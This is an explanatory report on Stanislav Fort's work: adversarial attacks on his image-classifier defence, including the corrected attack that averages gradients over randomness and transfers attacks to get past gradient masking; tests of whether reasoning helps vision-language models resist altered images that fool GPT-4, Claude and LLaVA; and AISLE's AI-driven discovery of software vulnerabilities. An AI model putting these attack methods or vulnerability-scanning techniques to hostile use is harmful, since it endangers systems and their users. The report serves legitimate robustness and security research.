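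Fort tried to reproduce the attack, got different results, and found a mistake in the critics' code. He describes the mistake in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025). The attack ran for up to 20 rounds. Each round kept its changes within 8/255, but measured them from the previous round's output instead of the original picture. The changes therefore added up to about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four, and could reach 160/255 after 20. Changes that large can obscure the picture with noise. Jie Zhang, the first author, agreed with Fort's diagnosis by email on 10 December 2024. Florian Tramèr, the senior author, apologised publicly two days later.

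### The corrected attack

The critics then published a corrected version with additional authors. With the changes limited to 8/255, Zhang and colleagues reduced robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. They had to get around two forms of gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist nearby.

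Randomness is one obstacle for an attacker, who normally follows the gradient, which shows how to change each colour value to make the network's answer worse. If the network shifts the picture and adds noise at random, each gradient fits one random version of the picture and may be wrong for the next. The attacker can average the gradients over many versions to find a direction that works for most of them.

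The other is CrossMax. In the example above, the final score for "car" is the −3 from Predictor 2. If the attacker raises Predictor 1's "car" score slightly, the median doesn't move, so the gradient doesn't reveal that fooling Predictor 1 completely would make "car" win. An ordinary average avoids this problem because every predictor's score affects the result. Zhang and colleagues therefore computed their attack on a version of the model without CrossMax, then used the altered pictures against the full defence.

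The success of this method shows that the full defence masked its gradients. Pictures made with a different version fooled the full defence far more often than pictures made by attacking it directly. Adversarial examples therefore existed within the bound, and the direct attacks had failed because they searched badly.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan had checked for gradient masking themselves by replacing parts of CrossMax in a self-ensemble with light adversarial training. With a plain average, robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 57.81% to about 40%. They argued that accidental masking would have caused a much larger drop. But the simplified model still had its random noise, which also hides gradients, and they didn't test whether the images that fooled it also fooled the full model. Keller Jordan ran this kind of transfer test for CrossMax alone in a public code project, *Evaluate CrossMax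 Ensemble*. Attacks built against a standard ensemble cut the robust accuracy of its CrossMax version from about 77% to about 2%. This suggests that CrossMax adds very little real robustness to fragile networks.

The corrected result also counts against the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis, because the model produced readable attacks and was still easy to fool. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's own experiments help explain why. They also made readable pictures by attacking undefended classifiers and CLIP. They built each change from pieces at many resolutions and added noise and shifts during the search. One such picture, a sea turtle altered by up to 30/255, made GPT-4, Bing Copilot and Claude 3 Opus report a cannon, though Gemini Advanced still identified a turtle. An attack can therefore be readable because of the search method. The defence uses the same resolutions, noise and shifts in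 its first step, so a simple attack on it will probably look readable whether or not the model is robust.

### Fort's reply

Fort dated his note 22 January 2025, a few days before the corrected version, so he was responding to the original near-zero result, not the later 11% and 14%. He defends the method on two grounds.

Fort first argues that the critics attacked a weak version, a model based on a short demonstration he had put online. He built a self-ensemble from all 54 layers of ResNet152 and ran his own adaptive attacks within the proper bound. He measured a robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 and called the figure preliminary. He doesn't describe these attacks in enough detail to show whether they avoided both kinds of masking. If 20% is right, it is well above the 0% of an undefended network, but less than half of the 48% in the original paper. The best adversarially trained model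 keeps more than 42%.

His second point is that a benchmark should not count every attack that fools a model as a failure, because some attacks change what the picture shows. In a November 2024 lecture at EPFL, a university in Lausanne, Fort showed the audience two pictures that had fooled his model within the 8/255 bound. The model took an altered house for a road and an altered sea for a mountain. Given a short list of classes to choose from, most of the audience made the same mistakes.

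This may be true of some pictures, but two chosen examples can't show how many. CIFAR pictures are also tiny and often hard to recognise, and a short list of answers makes it easier for people to agree with the model. To explain the drop from 48% to 14% this way, the attacks would have to change what people see in about a third of all the test pictures. Researchers could test that by showing a few hundred attacked pictures to people who don't know the model's answer. If the EPFL audience really saw a road, then at least some small changes like these do fool people, contrary to Fort's earlier claim.

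### Later tests and the current record

Nobody seems to have published a full adaptive test of the 54-layer version since then. Related defences have had mixed results. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes SAFER, a defence that also combines predictions from randomly altered copies of a picture. SAFER held up against AutoAttack when the attacker worked on a substitute model, but failed when the attacker targeted SAFER itself and averaged over the randomness. Changing the rule for combining predictions made almost no difference. The authors attribute the failure to the random changes themselves, which fits what happened to Fort's defence.

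Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had more success with a modest version of the idea in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*. They shift a picture by a few pixels in every direction, compute the network's features for each copy, shift the features back and average them. Adding this to an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 raised its accuracy under a strong gradient attack from 46.37% to 55.17%. When the attacker knew every shift and could use all the gradients, accuracy was 52.39%, about six points higher than without averaging. Most of that robustness came from the adversarial training.

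Adversarial training also still holds the records. On RobustBench, as of April 2026, the best robust accuracy within 8/255 is 73.71% on CIFAR-10, by a network trained with an additional 300 million synthetic images, and 42.66% on CIFAR-100. Fort's defence isn't on the leaderboard. Several models on it had their scores lowered after better attacks were tried. One CIFAR-10 model scored 75.28% on AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but later attacks reduced that to 73.10%.

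These records have barely changed since Fort's paper. When Bunzel (2026) examined the leaderboard in July 2026 for *VanillaBench*, the newest entries were from 2024. Bunzel also found that robust models are less accurate on ordinary pictures. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models averaged 93.65% accuracy without an attack, about six points below the best ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-100 the gap was 21 points. Part of the gap is due to the robust models' older architectures. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, the average robust model lost 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. A defence that worked without adversarial training would therefore be valuable even if it only equalled the current record. Fort's might not have avoided the loss of accuracy, since his best CIFAR-100 model without adversarial training classified only 67.71% of ordinary pictures correctly.

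### Can a model reason its way to robustness?

Fort's next paper on the subject, *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025), starts from adversarially trained models. It appeared at ICLR 2026 and examines whether a model becomes more robust if it does more computation before answering. Brian Bartoldson led the project and proposed its main hypothesis, and Fort contributed to the experimental design and writing.

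Wojciech Zaremba and others had found that longer reasoning protects language models against many text attacks but helps much less with images. On Attack-Bard, a set of 200 altered photographs, OpenAI's o1 was fooled 46% of the time with little reasoning and 39% of the time with the most. McDonald and colleagues suspected that reasoning can't help a model that has already misread the picture. For example, an ordinary vision-language model described an altered photograph of a coot, a black water bird, as an abstract image of a person swimming. Given this description, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered "seashore" however long it reasoned. A robust model described the same photograph as a black bird, possibly a duck. Given that description, Claude named the wrong species after little reasoning and the right one after more.

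They hypothesised that extra computation helps more when a model's training data resembles the attacked data. They tested this on three versions of LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about pictures. In one experiment, an attacker with full access to the model altered a picture by up to 64/255 to force a wrong answer about an object's colour, shape or texture. The researchers counted how many steps the attack needed, with and without a defensive instruction repeated up to five times. In a second experiment, the models classified the Attack-Bard photographs, either immediately or after writing out their reasoning.

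| Model | Adversarial training | Attack steps needed, no instruction | Attack steps needed, instruction five times | Attack-Bard accuracy, immediate answer | Attack-Bard accuracy, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | none | 6.2 | 7.4 | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA | image encoder only, 2/255 | 6.7 | 9.2 | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA | throughout, 8/255 | 25.4 | 63.2 | 62.0% | 73.0% |

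In both experiments, extra computation helped the most robust model more than the others. The result with the repeated instruction has limited practical use because the instruction contained the right answer, which a real user would not know in advance. For a question about the shape of a football, it told the model that a round football sat in the grass and that it should trust the text over the picture. This is still a good test of whether a model under attack can follow instructions. The number of steps also measures how hard an attack is, but not whether it eventually succeeds.

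The Attack-Bard experiment has no such hint, but it is a static evaluation in Fort's terms, because it uses a fixed set of pictures already altered to fool other models. The gains also differ less than the reported significance tests suggest. FARE-LLaVA's 9.5-point gain was significant and the undefended model's 6.5-point gain was not, but the difference between them is six of the 200 photographs. The comparison with unaltered photographs is more convincing, because reasoning raised the undefended model's accuracy by 12.5 points on those and by about half as much on the attacked ones, while the two robust models gained about as much on attacked photographs as on unaltered ones.

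McDonald and colleagues found a similar pattern in InternVL 3.5, a larger model with 20 billion parameters that was trained to reason. Thousands of words of reasoning did little for its robustness until they had adversarially trained its image encoder. But more initial robustness did not always mean a larger gain. When they trained the encoder in a way that made the model more accurate on attacked pictures from the start, but less accurate on ordinary ones, reasoning helped less. They suggest that this training had already provided most of the improvement that reasoning could have.

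## What has Fort's company shown about finding software flaws with AI?

AISLE has found hundreds of previously unknown flaws in important software, including some that remained after scans with Mythos, Anthropic's model for this kind of work. The people who maintain each program decided which flaws were real, so outsiders judged these findings from the start, unlike Fort's image defence, which looked strong until other people tested it. There is much less evidence for Fort's further argument that small, openly available models can match Mythos.

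A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can use, for example to crash the program or run commands on someone else's computer. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't know about until someone finds or uses it. A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A crash in a rarely used feature and a flaw that lets a stranger take over a server each count as one CVE, so CVE totals are a poor measure of severity.

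### The company and its method

AISLE launched publicly in October 2025. Fort's co-founders were Vlček, a former head of the antivirus company Avast, as chief executive, and Baloo, a security executive, as chief operating officer (AISLE, 2025). Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was among the investors. In its announcement, the company promised to cut the time needed to repair flaws from weeks or months to days or minutes, but gave no test results. In November 2026 the Canadian AI developer Cohere finished buying AISLE and appointed Fort its Vice President, AI Security. He is also joining the team that trains Cohere's models.

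AISLE has published only an outline of how its main system works:

1. The system scans a program's code, picks out the parts worth examining and looks for mistakes in them.
2. It checks whether each suspected flaw is real and how serious it is. Sometimes it also builds a demonstration that an attacker could use the flaw.
3. It writes a repair and tests it.
4. AISLE reports the flaw privately to the maintainers, who decide whether to accept it, fix it and publish an advisory.

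In *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*, Fort writes that people choose the targets and oversee the system but don't look for flaws. For important targets, they also review the reports and fixes, though he says their review rarely changes anything.

### Twelve flaws in OpenSSL

OpenSSL is a code library that encrypts a large share of internet traffic. On 27 January 2026 its maintainers released fixes for twelve vulnerabilities. The credits in Mraz (2026), *OpenSSL Security Advisory*, support AISLE's claim to have found all twelve, and Tomáš Mráz, OpenSSL's chief technology officer, confirmed that AISLE had disclosed them. A researcher at another company, Metadust, independently reported one of them 33 days after AISLE did. AISLE staff wrote or helped write five of the fixes. The advisory names people, so AISLE is the only source for how much of the work its AI did.

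OpenSSL rated one flaw High, one Moderate and ten Low. The worst allowed an incoming message to overflow a fixed-size area of memory before OpenSSL had checked any key. This could crash a program or possibly let an attacker run code. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, scored it 9.8 out of 10, according to heise's *OpenSSL: 12 security gaps*. A typical Low flaw was in a command-line tool that signed only the first 16 megabytes of a large file and then reported success.

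Fort chose OpenSSL because experts and automated tools had examined it for decades. Three of the flaws dated from 1998 to 2000, but several of the twelve were in rarely used features and may have survived because few people looked there. A commenter on Fort's post suspected that OpenSSL's code is in poor condition, and passed on a remark that none of the twelve affect BoringSSL, Google's version of the library. The commenter found AISLE's results on curl more impressive.

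AISLE also reported four problems in new OpenSSL code before its release. Fort calls this kind of prevention his ultimate goal. AISLE's tool now checks proposed changes to OpenSSL and curl.

### From 29 curl reports to six CVEs

curl is a program for transferring data, with more than 20 billion installations. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has seen both the worst and the best of AI flaw-finding. Only about 5% of the reports that curl received in 2025 described genuine vulnerabilities. In January 2026 he ended the programme that paid for them, because worthless AI-generated reports were taking up too much of his small team's time. AISLE had by then reported five flaws that earned CVEs. Around March the problem changed to what Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) calls "high quality chaos", a flood of good reports.

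On 24 August 2026 Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. AISLE then ran its own system, and the next day Stenberg posted "Mythos: 0 Aisle: 29". Within days his team had accepted six of AISLE's findings as vulnerabilities. They fixed all six in curl 8.22.0. Fort (2026) writes in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that the curl team rated them all Low severity and credited him as the reporter.

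Stenberg posted the count of 29 reports before his team had finished reviewing them. A report leads to a CVE only if the maintainers agree that it describes a security problem. Otherwise it may describe an ordinary bug, repeat something they already know, or be wrong. Stenberg explains on his blog that AI tools and human reporters are both still bad at judging when a bug is a vulnerability.

Fort doesn't say what happened to the other 23 reports, so six out of 29 is not AISLE's accuracy rate. By Fort's account, AISLE reported three of the six on 26 and 27 August, after Stenberg had counted 29, so those three may not be among the 29.

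The comparison with Mythos is still unusually good evidence, because Stenberg published the zero before AISLE started. It shows that AISLE could find flaws Mythos had missed, but not which system would find more in code neither had examined. Fort reports no test in the reverse order. The number of CVEs awaiting release rose from three to ten in those few days, so at least one of the seven new ones came from someone other than AISLE.

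An October 2026 press release, *AISLE's AI Security Platform Accounts for 75% of CVEs*, gives that figure for the latest curl release. The company adds that Stenberg had asked it for a comprehensive security review. As a maintainer who had complained loudly about useless reports, he probably wouldn't have asked if AISLE's had wasted his time.

The press release also puts AISLE's total at more than 500 validated findings. This is hard to compare with the company's earlier totals. A summary of a conference talk, Krivka and Vlček (2026), *AI Found 12 Zero-Days In OpenSSL*, already gives more than 500 verified vulnerabilities, which had led to 133 CVEs. It also gives a false-positive rate below 5%, which is AISLE's own figure and depends heavily on whether an ordinary bug reported as a vulnerability counts as a false positive.

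### Can small models match Mythos?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and at first gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers. Anthropic explains on its *Frontier Red Team* site that it wanted to let defenders secure important systems before similar models became widely available.

Fort replied within days in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, arguing that the advantage in AI cybersecurity lies in "the system, not the model". By "system" he means the procedure that selects code, checks findings and writes repairs, together with the expertise of the people who build it. An expensive model has to be used selectively, but cheap models can examine every part of a program, and he expects this wider search to make up for their weaker reasoning. Fort has a commercial interest in this conclusion because AISLE sells such a system.

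Fort tested small models on flaws that Anthropic had used to show what Mythos could do. He gave eight models the one faulty function behind a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD and told them that part of its input came from the network. All eight found the flaw. A 27-year-old flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, was harder. Only GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, worked out the whole problem, while Qwen3 32B called the code robust.

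These models received the relevant code, often with a hint about what kind of mistake to consider, so they didn't have to search for it. Fort calls the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. A commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared this to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding it in a haystack.

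False alarms were another problem. After a reader pointed out that one model still reported the FreeBSD flaw in the repaired code, Fort ran six models three times each on both versions. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty function, but also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired one. If one function in a thousand had a flaw, a model with those rates would find it but also raise about 666 false alarms on the other 999. The real number would probably be lower, because most functions look less suspicious than one that has just had a flaw repaired, but it could still overwhelm the maintainers.

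Fort's follow-up, *System Over Model*, tackles both problems with a simple public scanner called nano-analyzer. A cheap model first writes a security briefing on each file. A second request looks for flaws, and further requests challenge each finding and can search the rest of the code for evidence. This time the models had to find the FreeBSD flaw in a file of 1,653 lines. Three models took part in both experiments, with three runs in each condition:

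| Model | Function alone: found the flaw | Function alone: false alarm after repair | Whole file with scanner: found the flaw | Whole file with scanner: false alarm after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The scanner made a large difference to GPT-OSS-20b's results, which supports Fort's view that the system matters. But two of the three models missed the flaw more often with the scanner. The last column counts only false reports of this flaw, not other mistaken reports about the same file.

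Fort then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, which has about 35,000 files. He used GPT-5.4-nano, a small model that OpenAI sells access to but doesn't release for download. The scan and his other experiments that weekend cost less than $100 in total. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic checks. His team reviewed the 30 to 40 highest-ranked ones, with help from other AI coding tools, and found some real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and the FreeBSD security team began investigating another that was about 26 years old.

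A small model can help find new flaws in a large body of code without being told where to look. Fort doesn't report how many of the 30 to 40 findings were real, so it is unclear how efficiently the model does this. His tests also don't show that the flaw Mythos found would have ranked high enough in a full scan for anyone to review it. The scanner reliably detected only a handful of AISLE's 15 OpenSSL flaws from 2025 and early 2026, and Fort expects this simple approach to miss most of them.

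### The comparison with AISLE's full system

Critics also questioned what Fort had tested. The forum post *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* notes that his follow-up doesn't claim to have found the OpenBSD flaw again, and that he asked the models to describe how an attack might work, not to build one and try it. Fort accepts that Mythos is probably ahead at building attacks, but he thinks defenders need to do this much less often than they need to find and repair flaws.

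In the discussion on LessWrong, Fort defended himself by pointing to AISLE's public record against Mythos. AISLE's main system uses a range of models, which have included Anthropic's, and Fort doesn't say which models found which flaws. The record therefore shows what a good system can do with widely available models, which may be large and expensive, but not that small open models would have found the same flaws.

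Anthropic objects more generally to tests on known flaws, because the answer may have been in a model's training data. That is unlikely to explain the GPT-OSS models' FreeBSD result, because OpenAI released them in 2025 and the flaw became public in March 2026. The more serious weakness is that Fort knew which function or file to give the models.

In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* (June 2026), Fort claims that AISLE matches Anthropic's Mythos at finding flaws, but not at building attacks or at general reasoning. He counts three FreeBSD CVEs for each company, and AISLE found its three after Anthropic's showcase flaws had been repaired. In the April 2026 OpenSSL release, he counts five CVEs for AISLE and one for Anthropic. AISLE had already reported that one 63 days earlier and written the fix.

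Such counts depend on how long each team searched, where it looked and how much it has disclosed. Fort acknowledges that Anthropic may have unpublished findings and that nobody outside the company knows how thoroughly it searched OpenSSL. Teams with equal counts can also have found flaws of different severity, and the flaw Anthropic showcased let an attacker take complete control of a machine over the network.

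The same limits apply to the ranking by UC Berkeley's Vulnerability Initiative, which tracks public CVEs credited to AI agents. By Fort's account, AISLE came first in three of the ranking's eight categories: the total number of CVEs, the variety of flaw types, and coverage of the 25 most dangerous types. Anthropic and Google led one each. AISLE's three categories overlap, since a team that reports more flaws will usually cover more types. The ranking measures published output and doesn't compare systems on the same code with the same budget, or count their false alarms.

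Anthropic later described these abilities as less exclusive. Vlček reports in *Control Is the New Frontier in Security AI* that when the US government restricted access to Anthropic's newer models in June 2026, the company said other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do similar work. This supports Fort's view that defenders don't need Mythos in particular. But GPT-5.5 is also a large model from a leading company, so it does little to support the case for small models.

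### Attackers, defenders and control of the tools

Fort believes AI helps defenders more than attackers because, he argues, finding flaws has always been the hard part and repairs are easier to scale. One repair to a library such as OpenSSL also protects every program that installs the new version. In June he compared software to a castle wall with loose bricks. An attacker has to work out which bricks to pull and in what order, but a defender can cement each loose brick back in without knowing the attacker's plan.

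But attackers can run the same $100 scan without having to persuade a maintainer, write a fix or wait for users to install it. At AISLE's launch, Vlček said that AI had so far changed the economics of security "almost entirely in favor of malicious actors". Stenberg's experience also makes Fort's claim about repairs look optimistic. curl received hundreds of AI-assisted reports within a few months, and its team had to assess them all. OpenSSL and curl have attentive maintainers, and Fort limits his claim to key projects that update often. For neglected software, cheaper discovery could easily help attackers more than defenders.

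He nevertheless made nano-analyzer public because he thinks software becomes safer when its maintainers can use the tools that find its flaws. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, Baloo accepts that open models can help attackers as well as defenders, but argues that restrictions can widen the gap between rich organisations and everyone else. Anthropic's staged release gives chosen defenders a head start but doesn't help small projects outside that group.

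In a talk at NATO headquarters in spring 2026, Fort also warned officials that a single government directive could cut off defences that depend on one US company. About three weeks later, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't easily separate those users from the rest, so it shut off both models for every customer.

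AISLE offers a system that runs on the customer's own hardware, without an internet connection if necessary. The shutdown was a good reason to have one, at least as a backup. But customers who give up outside models may find fewer flaws, and Fort's public tallies don't separate the flaws AISLE found with local models from those it found with commercial ones.
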